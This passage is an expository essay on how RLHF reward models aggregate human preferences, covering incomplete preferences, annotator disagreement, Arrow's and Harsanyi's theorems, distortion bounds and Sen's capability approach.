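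A reward model scores each output separately, so it cannot represent cases where an annotator's judgment of one answer depends on the other answer she sees. She may think a short answer about cold remedies is good until she sees a longer one that gives the maximum dose. She has then learned what was missing, so her earlier approval is a worse guide than her later judgment. But if she rejects a plain answer only because the one beside it makes it look dull, her label is of little help to a user who will see just one answer.

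### No preference, or indifference?

The people discussed so far have too many rankings, but people may also have none. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better, which leaves open whether he was indifferent between them.

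Philosophers answer such questions with the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz used in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). If the student were indifferent, a slight improvement to one option should settle the matter, as adding a penny settles a choice between two identical £10 notes. But if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight, he would probably be as torn as before. He therefore neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. His preferences are incomplete, so they violate the first condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

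Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang argues that they can be comparable but "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. In her example, Mozart is clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, who then improves by tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. At that point neither artist seems more creative, but Chang doubts that any one tiny step could make two comparable artists incomparable, so she thinks they are still comparable. A minority of philosophers think that one option is always better or the two are equal, but that we sometimes cannot tell which. Wang replies that the student's choice would still be hard even if the student could predict the consequences of both options exactly.

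As Wang points out, a single reward function presupposes completeness, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a eulogy for his grandmother. Answer A is solemn, answer B is funny, and A+ is A with one clumsy sentence repaired. Annotators nearly all choose A+ over A, but they cannot rank either against B, and when forced to choose, they split evenly. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of −0.66, B a score of 0 and A+ a score of 0.66.

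| Comparison | Labels for the first answer | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ against B | 50% | 66% |
| B against A | 50% | 66% |

The 95% majority alone would put A+ about 2.9 above A. The two even splits alone would put all three answers level. Fitting all three comparisons together puts A+ 1.33 above A, with B between them, although the labels show an even split between B and each of the other two.

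With fewer labels, the model's fit looks better but its predictions get worse. If nobody had compared A+ with B, the model could match the other two pairs perfectly by giving A and B the same score and A+ a score 2.9 higher. It would then predict that 95% of annotators would choose A+ over B. In real data, annotators never compare most pairs of outputs, so a reward model routinely makes predictions of this kind.

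Training then magnifies the difference. Standard RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. At a common penalty weight of 0.1, the best solution multiplies the odds of writing A+ instead of B by exp(0.66/0.1), or more than 700, so the man will almost certainly get a solemn eulogy because someone fixed a sentence in it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing incomplete preferences with several numbers instead of one. Suppose the eulogies are scored for solemnity, humour and style, and A gets 8, 2 and 5, A+ gets 8, 2 and 6, and B gets 2, 8 and 5. A+ is at least as good as A on every count, but both score higher than B for solemnity and lower for humour, so neither can be ranked against B. However, this method treats too many choices as hard. A friendly answer that omits the risk of an overdose scores higher for friendliness and lower for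 safety than a curt answer that mentions it, and nobody should find that choice hard. Wang makes the same objection, and adds that the method cannot distinguish options that people find equal from options they cannot rank.

### Why do annotators agree only about three times in four?

When OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022, its annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a second group, whose labels it did not use for training, agreed on about 77%. Guessing would give 50%. Anthropic, also in 2022, reported that its researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time. Expertise does not seem to raise agreement much. For GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test, experienced professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations and agreed 71% of the time.

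Some published figures for annotator agreement are higher partly because of how developers clean the data. For its 2025 HelpSteer3 dataset, Nvidia collected several annotations of each comparison and kept the three that agreed most. This removes careless labels, but also the views of people who saw the answers differently.

An agreement rate of 73% has at least three possible explanations. Annotators may share a definite preference about every pair but make mistakes. They may have no preference about some pairs and pick at random. Or they may have definite preferences that differ, which raises the question of how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. The table shows how much error, random choice or disagreement would be enough to produce this rate on its own.

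| Explanation | What would produce 73% agreement | How often an annotator would repeat her own label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Each annotator errs 16% of the time | 73% |
| No preference | Annotators pick at random on 54% of pairs and agree on the rest | 73% |
| Different tastes | Annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair | 100% |

Showing annotators the same pair twice would therefore help to distinguish differences in taste from the other explanations. Published agreement rates for preference data usually compare different people, so they can't be used to make this distinction. In studies of gambles published between 1989 and 1994 by Colin Camerer, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, and John Hey and Chris Orme, people shown the same pair twice changed their choice between a quarter and a third of the time. If annotators change their choices as often when two answers are close, this would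 account for much of the disagreement between them, but chatbot answers may be easier to tell apart than gambles.

In a 2025 study, Michael Zhang and colleagues examined why annotators disagree, using two public datasets that kept each annotator's label. They traced most disagreements to ambiguous requests and to different tastes in style, such as length and format, and fewer to errors. Standard reward models often scored one answer well above the other even where annotators had split. The study suggests that different tastes matter a good deal, but taste is the researchers' interpretation of why people disagreed. An annotator with no preference who happens to pick the shorter answer gives the same label as one who likes brevity.

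Mistakes and missing preferences are harder to separate. Repeating a pair doesn't separate them, as the table shows, and neither does slightly improving one of the texts. The annotators who split evenly over the eulogies may each have a slight preference that they struggle to detect because the texts are so different, whereas A+ and A are easy to compare because they differ in one sentence. The labels would then be the same as if the annotators had no preference. The eulogies show that the Bradley–Terry rule fails, since it allows no pair to be harder to judge than its scores imply, but they don't show that the annotators' preferences are incomplete. Giving annotators more time might help, because someone with a faint preference should become more consistent as she studies the texts, while someone with none may stay undecided however long she looks.

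### What a tie button does

Developers could let annotators say they have no preference. An interface that allows ties roughly does this, but Anthropic's early eight-point scale forced a choice.

In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed 81% of the time on their MT-Bench test when only votes for a winner were counted, but 63% of the time when ties were included. Part of the drop occurs because random guessing gives 33% agreement with three options, compared with 50% with two. But people also disagree about whether there is a winner, and a developer who discards ties doesn't see that disagreement.

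People forced to choose between two answers they cannot rank do not always choose at random. They may fall back on whatever is easy to see. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists several habits that survey researchers know well, such as favouring the first or last item shown, and warns that larger samples do not remove them. A developer can cancel out a habit of choosing the first answer by varying the order, but this does not work for a habit of choosing the longer answer, because an answer is the same length wherever it appears. The fewer real preferences annotators have, the more the reward model learns from habits like these.

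Statisticians have adapted the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. Roger Davidson's 1970 version, for example, makes ties likely when two scores are close. This suits an annotator who finds two answers equally good, but not one who cannot rank the eulogies, because the model would still predict that the repaired sentence breaks the tie. A form could offer "equally good" and "I can't rank these" as separate buttons. Annotators might use the second to avoid work, so the developer would need to check some of their answers by slightly improving one option and asking again.

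### Keeping only rankings that nothing contradicts

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way of judging welfare that does not require consistent choices. One option counts as better than another for a person if she never chooses the second when the first is available, regardless of the other options or how the choice is presented. Where her choices conflict, the rule does not rank the two options.

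Suppose a woman would pay up to $16 for the cordless keyboard after thinking about a low number and up to $56 after thinking about a high one. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, she is better off with the keyboard than with $10, because she would pay $10 in either case, and better off with $60 than with the keyboard. The rule doesn't rank the keyboard against $30, because she would pay that much only after thinking about the high number. If Anna's willingness to pay for the footbridge varied in the same way, a cost-benefit analysis would produce a range instead of a single figure and might not settle whether to build the bridge.

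Applied to training data, the rule would keep a label only if the annotator gave the same ranking whichever answer came first, whether they compared the answers directly or rated each one separately, and when asked again a week later. It would keep the label ranking A+ above A but discard the labels comparing either solemn eulogy with the funny one.

This would be expensive, and it would throw away good labels. An annotator who has a firm preference but slips 5% of the time has only a 60% chance of giving the right label ten times in a row. The developer would have to accept labels that an annotator gives nearly every time, and choose a cutoff. Deleting a label also does not teach a reward model that people have no preference. The model will still score the funny eulogy based on what it learned from other texts, so it needs some way to record that a comparison has no settled answer.

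The rule also keeps mistakes that people make consistently. If users prefer flattery in every format, none of their choices contradicts that preference. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to set aside a choice if separate evidence shows that the person misunderstood her options. When a flattering answer makes factual claims, a developer can often get that evidence by checking them.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

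Many behavioural economists hope to recover what people would have chosen if they had made no errors. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this programme in 2016 as "preference purification". They argued that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

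Their example adapts Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's cafeteria, where customers tend to take whatever food is at the front. In the adapted version, a customer has unlimited attention, memory and self-control, but still takes whichever of cake or fruit is in front, because it looks more appealing there. He has made no error of reasoning, so there is nothing to correct that would reveal which he truly prefers. Hausman replied that economists can correct particular mistakes without believing that people have a rational agent inside them. That seems right about Ron, who was wrong about his medicine, but correcting mistakes would not show which food the customer prefers.

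Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews support both sides. Nine of the 11 students changed an answer when they saw the inconsistency, as people do when they have made a mistake. But revising either the choice or the price would have made their answers consistent, and an experimenter was pressing them to revise one or the other.

AI researchers purify preferences too. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues adjusted the results of AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots, to estimate which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. This is sensible when judges favor longer answers that are no more helpful. But some people want a longer answer for what the extra paragraphs contain, and the adjustment does not distinguish that preference from a bias toward length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related argument that programs that correct for a list of known biases will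 infer the wrong preferences whenever the list leaves one out.

Rodemann and colleagues would rely less on observed choices and more on rules that people accept on reflection, since people are better at stating principles of rational choice than at following them. This gives the annotators little guidance on the eulogies. The principle that preferences should be transitive and complete requires them to rank A+ against B somehow, but it doesn't determine which should come first.

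Sugden (2006) suggests giving up the search for a ranking. Where people lack stable and coherent preferences, he would judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people instead of by how well they satisfy preferences. The customer in the cafeteria is well served if he can have cake or fruit, whichever he feels like. A chatbot could likewise show the grieving man a solemn eulogy and a funny one and let him choose. The developer would still need labels to find the best solemn version, since annotators do have preferences about that, but would not use them to decide between solemn and funny.

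Offering a choice works less well when the user cannot judge the options, as with the cold remedies, or when the system has to act without waiting for an answer. Wang's example is a driverless car, which must constantly choose a path that balances safety against comfort and progress. Its passengers may have no settled view of how much extra risk a smoother ride is worth, but engineers have to assign a value to that trade-off before the car can drive.

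## How does a pooled reward model weigh one person's preferences against another's?

Even if each passenger knew how much extra risk a smoother ride was worth to them, passengers would disagree, and the engineers would still have to pick one setting for all of them. Developers face the same problem when they train one reward model on many annotators' labels.

Suppose Priya and Tom share an office with one thermostat. She prefers 19 degrees and he prefers 22. These rankings give little help in deciding who should give way, because they don't show whether Tom finds 19 slightly chilly or is too cold to type. We would have to compare what each of them stands to lose.

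### Choosing for a group without comparing its members

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society without such comparisons. He set four conditions:

- The rule produces a complete and transitive ranking, whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher too.
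- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Nobody is a dictator, someone whose preferences society follows whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. A standard proof uses decisive groups, whose members get their way whenever they agree, whatever others want. By the second condition, the whole population is decisive. The proof then divides any decisive group in two, which can be illustrated with a town choosing between a park, a library and a pool.

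| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the group | Park | Library | Pool |
| Second half of the group | Library | Pool | Park |
| Everyone else | Pool | Park | Library |

The whole decisive group prefers the library to the pool, so society does too. If society also ranks the park above the pool, the first half of the group gets its way against everyone else. If society doesn't, it must rank the library above the park, because it already ranks the library above the pool, and the second half gets its way against everyone else. By the independence condition, whichever half gets its way would win on the same pair whatever people thought of the third option, and a further step extends its power to every pair. Every decisive group of two or more therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeated division ends with a single decisive person, a dictator.

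A rule of this kind uses only people's rankings, so it cannot favour the pool on the grounds that its supporters would gain most. Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that cardinal utilities do not remove the difficulty if nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. Such comparisons make other rules possible, and the kind of comparison needed depends on the rule.

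Suppose plan X gives Priya 10 units of utility and Tom 2, while plan Y gives her 6 and him 4. Adding the units favours X, by 12 to 10. A rule that favours whoever is worst off selects Y, because Tom then gets 4 instead of 2. Tripling Tom's numbers would give Y the higher total, by 18 to 16, so to add utilities we need to know how his units compare with hers. We don't need to know where his scale starts, because adding 10 to both his numbers raises both totals equally. But adding 10 would make Priya the worse off under either plan, and the worst-off rule would then select X, so applying that rule requires comparing people's levels of utility.

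### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences among gambles obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. He proved that social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

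*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify judging AI systems by such a sum.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each person's scale has an arbitrary unit, so we could double Tom's utilities and halve his weight without changing W. Equal weights therefore mean nothing until somebody fixes the units, which requires the kind of comparison between people that Robbins excluded from economic science. Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by imagining themselves in one another's position, with one another's tastes. Sen also doubted that utilities inferred from gambles measure welfare at all, since they reflect how cautious a person is as well as how much she gains.

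### The comparison hidden in the labels

When a developer pools labels, the labels determine how much each person's preferences count, even though the developer never writes down any weights. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B by 0.1 units of utility, that 40% prefer B by 1 unit, and that we can compare these amounts between people. For every 100 annotators, choosing A benefits its supporters by 6 units in total and choosing B benefits its supporters by 40, so the sum of utilities favours B.

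Which answer wins more labels depends on the mistakes people make. In the table, annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, where the gap between the two answers' scores is the strength of an annotator's preference multiplied by their reliability, β.

| How people label | A's share in the first group | A's share in the second group | A's share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes mistakes | 100% | 0% | 60% |
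| Everyone has β = 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| First group has β = 10, second has β = 1 | 73% | 27% | 55% |

When nobody makes mistakes, each label shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much, so A wins. When everyone has the same β, people with little at stake choose almost at random and people with more at stake choose more consistently, so B wins, as it does when utilities are summed. In the last row, the first group cares as little as before but labels ten times more consistently, perhaps because its members have had more practice, and A wins again.

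A first group that preferred A by 1 and labelled no more carefully than anyone else would produce the same labels. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the labels therefore treats the practised annotators' consistency as strength of preference. It counts them as though they felt ten times as much, as the Brahmin in Robbins's story claimed to, although they have made no such claim.

The number of labels a person supplies also affects how much their preferences count. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model trained on pooled labels can have the same average effect on everyone's welfare as picking a labeller at random for each question and doing what she chooses. An annotator who supplies ten times as many labels as another is then ten times as likely to be picked. The proof assumes that people's utilities are weighted sums of the same features, that users ask the same kinds of questions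 that appeared in training, and that the model gives each answer as often as its score implies.

Reinforcement learning usually goes further than that, as it did with the eulogies. If A gets 60% of the labels and the model starts out writing the two answers equally often, training at the same penalty weight would lead it to write A 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer B would hardly ever see it.

### How a third answer can change the winner

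With more than two answers, the result also depends on which ones annotators compare. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study labels that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. An annotator's identity is one example, and the standard she was applying is another. They prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry rule to such labels ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting method from eighteenth-century France. Here an option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

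BC(a) = the average, over all options b, of P(a over b)

The proof assumes unlimited labels, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can assign any score to any option.

Imagine 100 annotators compare a short, a medium and a long answer about mending a dripping tap. Sixty rank the short answer first, then the medium, then the long. The other 40 want more detail and rank the medium answer first, then the long, then the short.

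| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against medium | Wins against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the short answer to each of the others, but the medium answer has the highest Borda count. With the long answer's score set at 0, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for short and 1.55 for medium. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators will choose medium over short, but 60% choose short. Without the comparisons involving the long answer, short would have scored higher than medium.

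This breaks Arrow's independence condition. *Aggregation* explains that the Borda count avoids Arrow's result by meeting only a weaker condition, which lets the number of options a person ranks between two others affect how those two compare. There is some sense in this, because the 40 put the short answer two places below the medium one, while the 60 put the medium answer only one place below the short one, which may mean that the 40 care more. But the Borda count treats every place in every person's ranking as worth the same, even if that person can barely tell the three answers apart.

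The result can also depend on the mix of answers being compared. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding similar options can change the Borda winner. If developers draw both answers in each pair at random from one pool, the medium answer wins when long answers make up more than a fifth of the pool, and the short answer wins otherwise. The answers usually come from the model being trained, so its tendency to write long ones could decide a disagreement between users.

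Annotators who understood this could gain by lying. If the 60 claimed to like the medium answer least, its average would fall to 40% and the short answer would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks options in the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably spread-out pattern for every option. The two orders can differ when a minority feels strongly about one option. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly improves the advice for most students and badly harms those who need the money. The researchers also prove that no method can always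 recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### When everyone agrees and the model does not

When every annotator prefers one answer to another, the Borda count at least ranks the preferred answer higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee no longer holds when the reward model's design limits the scores it can assign. The paper studies linear reward models, which score each answer by adding up its features with fixed weights. For some sets of rankings, a linear model fitted with the Bradley–Terry rule scores one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first. The fitted model can also disagree with the majority on some pairs, even when some choice of weights would match the majority on every pair.

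A linear model can raise an answer's score only by changing the weight on some feature, which also changes the scores of all the other answers with that feature. The weights that best fit the pairs people disagree about can therefore reverse the ranking of a pair they agree on. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with a wide class of training objectives besides the usual one, and they design a rule that avoids both failures. They don't estimate how often the failures occur, and their theorem assumes the features are fixed, whereas developers often adjust them during training.

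### How much welfare can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a method trained on comparisons can fall short of the best model for users on average. If the best possible model would give users an average utility of 0.6 and the trained one gives them 0.3, the loss factor is 2. The distortion of a method is the largest such factor over all possible groups of users:

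distortion = the maximum of (best achievable average utility ÷ average utility under the trained model)

They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that everyone labels with the same β, and that the number of users who give labels is unlimited. If each user gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, achieves this limit. RLHF does worse. Without the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion is always above the limit with three or more options, but never above the limit squared.

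| β | How often a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people label more accurately, because their mistakes carry information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another, as the example of answers A and B showed. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) points out that if voters rank the options without any mistakes, even the best voting rules can lose more and more welfare as the number of options grows.

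The admissions chatbot illustrates the case behind the lower limit. Suppose 20% of students rate an answer about the Pell Grant at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest rate it at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. If β is 5, the grant answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other answer. The grant answer has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.08, but the pooled labels don't distinguish it from them. A method that therefore has to guess among many answers will probably lose about 60% of the achievable welfare.

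In practice, RLHF penalizes the trained model for moving away from the original model, and this penalty can make the distortion grow exponentially with β. Suppose annotators mostly compare two answers with a popular third one that the original model almost never writes. The scores of the first two then reflect how each fares against the third, and may put them in the wrong order. Because the trained model has to stay close to the original, it can in practice only choose between those two. If developers select pairs so that certain answers tend to appear together, the distortion can have no upper bound.

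These bounds describe worst cases and do not estimate what users of any real chatbot lose. They also depend on comparisons between people. They assume that one user's rating of 1 counts as much as another's, and that two users with the same gap between their ratings are equally likely to make a labelling mistake. If practised annotators label ten times more consistently than others, as in the last row of the table about A and B, the bounds no longer apply.

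### Other ways of combining preferences

A reward model could at least record that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single one, and tested these models on Anthropic data in which some labels were for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. For 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A model that judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its spread did so for 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

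The disagreement in that test was between two standards. If it were between people, judging by the lowest scores would give whoever objected most something close to a veto, and judging by the average would mean returning to the sum of utilities. Both methods require everyone's scores to be on the same scale.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single reward model departs further from a group's preferences when those preferences are more distinctive and when the group supplies a smaller share of the labels. In one of their experiments, most annotators wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. Ordinary RLHF made the reviews very positive but did not make them concise. Their method infers groups from the labels, fits a reward model to each, and trains the language model to raise the average score of whichever group scores lowest.

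Choosing the answer that is best for the worst-off group requires comparing score levels across groups, but under a Bradley–Terry model, labels determine only the differences between scores within each group. Suppose one group scores A at 1 and B at 0, while another scores A at 0 and B at 1. Neither answer is better for the worst-off group. If we add 5 to both of the second group's scores, the predicted labels stay the same, but the first group now has the lower score under either answer, so A is better for the worst-off group. Developers could set the score of the original model's answers to zero in every group, but that assumes those answers serve every group equally well.

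Wojtowicz and colleagues use a baseline of this sort for individuals. They maximise the sum of utilities on condition that nobody does worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Whether someone falls below that floor doesn't depend on her units, so checking the condition requires no comparison with other people, though maximising the sum still does. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot answers. Some of these people fell below the floor both under pooled training and when the model simply maximised the sum. Imposing the floor protected them but lowered average utility, and most of that reduction came from protecting a few people with unusual preferences.

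Other researchers would choose a voting rule explicitly. Maura Rivero (2025), in *Essays in Economic Theory and AI*, favours maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind Nash learning. In the dripping tap example, this rule always picks the short answer, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. If three equal groups ranked the park, library and pool so that each option lost to another by majority, the rule would give each a one-third chance. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows how different training objectives correspond to different voting rules, so a developer can select an objective for the rule it implements. These methods stop irrelevant options from changing the result when there is a clear majority. But they count mild and strong preferences equally when people label accurately, and when people make mistakes, they still treat more consistent choices as stronger preferences.

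Asking annotators how strongly they feel seems more direct, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators reported their utilities, ordinary regression would recover the average utility. But one annotator's 8 out of 10 may be another's 6, and anyone who wants more influence can claim that every preference is overwhelming. A developer could rescale the reports so that each person's favourite answer gets 1 and least favourite gets 0. This assumes everyone has the same amount at stake. With only two answers, rescaling also turns the ratings back into votes, so A again beats B by 60 to 40.

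Priya and Tom wouldn't need to compare their discomfort if each had an office, and personalisation offers users something similar. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one model whose answers depend on which groups a user belongs to, and judge it in each group against the best fixed mixture of answers for that group. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning that ignored groups.

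Personalisation avoids weighing one group's gains against another's, but within each group the method still averages utilities on a common scale and assumes that all members have the same β. The averaging matters less as members' tastes converge, and the distortion approaches 1 when nearly all of them share a favourite. Personalisation also doesn't help when an answer affects someone other than the user, for example if a man asks a chatbot for advice about his brother.

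### Are equal votes fair enough?

A defender of pooled labels could reply that they are like votes and were never meant to measure welfare. When a town votes on whether to build a swimming pool, each resident gets one vote, however much they would enjoy the pool. This is because residents have an equal claim to be heard, and because nobody trusts an official to measure their neighbours' enjoyment. A vote between two options also gives people no reason to exaggerate, since only the direction of their preference counts.

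This is a good defence of voting, but ordinary RLHF doesn't give people equal votes. People who supply more labels or label more consistently count for more, and the choice of which answers to compare can change the result. Developers could correct some of this by giving each annotator the same total weight and keeping near-copies of answers out of the comparisons. Counting the votes of paid annotators is harder to justify, because they may have no authority to decide for the people who will use the model. A developer that defends its reward scores as a fair count of votes also can't present a higher average score as evidence that users are better off.

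Even a properly run vote among the admissions chatbot's users would leave out the Pell Grant if 80% of them preferred to read about something else. Democracies don't usually let a majority decide everything, and they often guarantee certain kinds of help to the people who need it. The company could likewise require the chatbot to mention the grant to anyone who might qualify. To justify that rule, it would have to claim that paying for college matters more to a poor student than a shorter answer does to a rich one. Most people would readily accept this comparison, although no number of pooled labels could establish it.

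## What does the capability approach put in place of preferences?

People can compare what the Pell Grant will enable a poor student to do with what a shorter answer will enable a rich student to do, and judge that the grant matters more. Sen (1979) argued in *Equality of What?* that we should judge people's advantages by such comparisons.

### Dividing £100

One of Sen's examples is a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any income as another person. For illustration, suppose Lena and Owen have £100 to share. Lena's satisfaction is the square root of the number of pounds she gets. Owen, who cannot walk, gets half as much satisfaction from any sum as she would. The table shows his share under three rules, and how it changes if a cheerful temperament gives him 5 extra units of satisfaction whatever his income.

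| Rule | Owen's share | His share if he is cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Make their total satisfaction as large as possible | £20 | £20 |
| Make their satisfaction equal | £80 | £36 |
| Give them equal resources | £50 | £50 |

The first rule gives Owen only £20, because an extra pound does more for Lena than for him until she has £80. The second rule compensates him, but only while he is unhappy. If he is cheerful, they both reach 8 units when he has just £36, although he still can't walk. Sen suggests that such a man might be cheerful by nature, or because he expects a reward in the next life, or because he has low aspirations.

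The third rule follows the American philosopher John Rawls, who judged people's shares by "primary goods" such as income and liberties, which he presumed every rational person wants. Sen objected that people need different amounts of these goods to achieve the same things, depending on their health, body size, climate and working conditions.

Suppose we think Owen should get help with a wheelchair even if he is cheerful and already has his £50. Sen concluded that our reason must be that Owen cannot move about. He called the ability to move about a basic capability, as were the abilities to meet one's nutritional needs and to take part in the life of the community. He claimed that things other than satisfaction matter to how well someone is doing, not that satisfaction is irrelevant.

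### What a person can do with a bicycle

Sen developed the idea over the next twenty years. His most influential account of it is *Development as Freedom* (1999), according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as cycling to work or being well fed. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. Conversion factors determine how much someone can do with a given resource.

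Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use the standard example of a bicycle, which greatly expands what its owner can do in the Netherlands but may be useless in a desert. The climate and the roads are environmental conversion factors. The owner's strength to ride is a personal factor, and her neighbours' tolerance of women on bicycles is a social one.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt Sen's notation to write this as

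b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is a list of a person's resources, s is the relevant features of her society, and c is her own characteristics. The function f is the way she chooses to use her resources, and b is a list of the functionings that result. Her freedom, Q, is the set of every b she could achieve by choosing among the resources and uses open to her. A woman who owns a bicycle but walks to work may have the same b as a neighbour who walks because she has no bicycle, but the bicycle owner has a larger Q.

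Sen's best-known illustration compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, but only the one who is fasting could eat. An economist who looks at preferences can usually tell them apart too, because the starving person wants food. But if the starving person has been hungry for so long that she no longer hopes for a proper meal, her preferences may not reveal the difference, while her capabilities still do.

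### Should there be a list?

Not every freedom is worth expanding. The capability to become a hitman, an example from Ratti and Graves, does nothing for human flourishing. Nussbaum therefore drew up a list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She holds that governments should secure a threshold level of each for every citizen, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another.

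Sen has declined to fix a list of capabilities. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) argues that the choice should depend on the purpose and remain open to public discussion. He also pointed out that which capabilities matter most can change with circumstances. Given India's poverty and the technology available in 1947, he thought it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made that an important capability.

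Nussbaum has the better case when people need something they can enforce, because a citizen can hardly sue her government over a capability that nobody has written down. Sen's case is stronger on narrower questions, such as whether a bus service helps the elderly, since most of Nussbaum's ten capabilities will be irrelevant. Her list also leaves a lot undecided because it doesn't set the thresholds. She expects each country to do that through its own legislature and courts.

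### Paternalism and weights

The obvious worry is that someone else now decides what is good for people, which the ordinalists wanted to avoid. Nussbaum replies that governments should generally aim at capabilities and leave functionings to the individual, so they should make sure everyone can eat but let people fast if they choose. London and Heidari likewise see no reason to force time off on someone who could rest but works long hours because she loves her job.

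London and Heidari allow interference in rare cases. Suppose a man who is deep in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. They think this is justified if the friend knows what the man would choose on reflection, the man is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off does him no disproportionate harm. The justification depends on the man's own goals, so it does not allow the friend to decide where he should go.

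Under these replies, people remain free to turn down an option, but somebody still has to pay for the option. If a town spends £100 per resident on a theatre, a woman who dislikes plays can stay at home, but she can't have the £100 instead. This is mild paternalism, and most public services involve some of it.

Weighing one capability against another is harder. Suppose a council can afford either a clinic, scoring 8 for residents' health and 4 for their mobility, or a bus route, scoring 5 and 6. The clinic has the higher total if health gets more than 40% of the weight. Residents whose preferred weights for health range from 50% to 70% can therefore choose the clinic without agreeing on a figure, but they can't if the range is 30% to 70%. Sen accepts that some comparisons will remain unsettled, but Sugden, reviewing Sen's work in 1993, asked how usable the framework was when reasonable people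 disagree so much about the good life.

The capability approach still relies on preferences to some extent. Sen conceded in 1979 that any ranking of capabilities would draw on preferences that people broadly share and on their society's conventions about what matters most. But the residents are judging how much health should count for anyone. They can argue about it, and a rich resident's view need not count for more, as it would if the council added up what people would pay. Discussion may not help much, though, if most residents have learned to expect poor health.

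### Whatever a person may come to want

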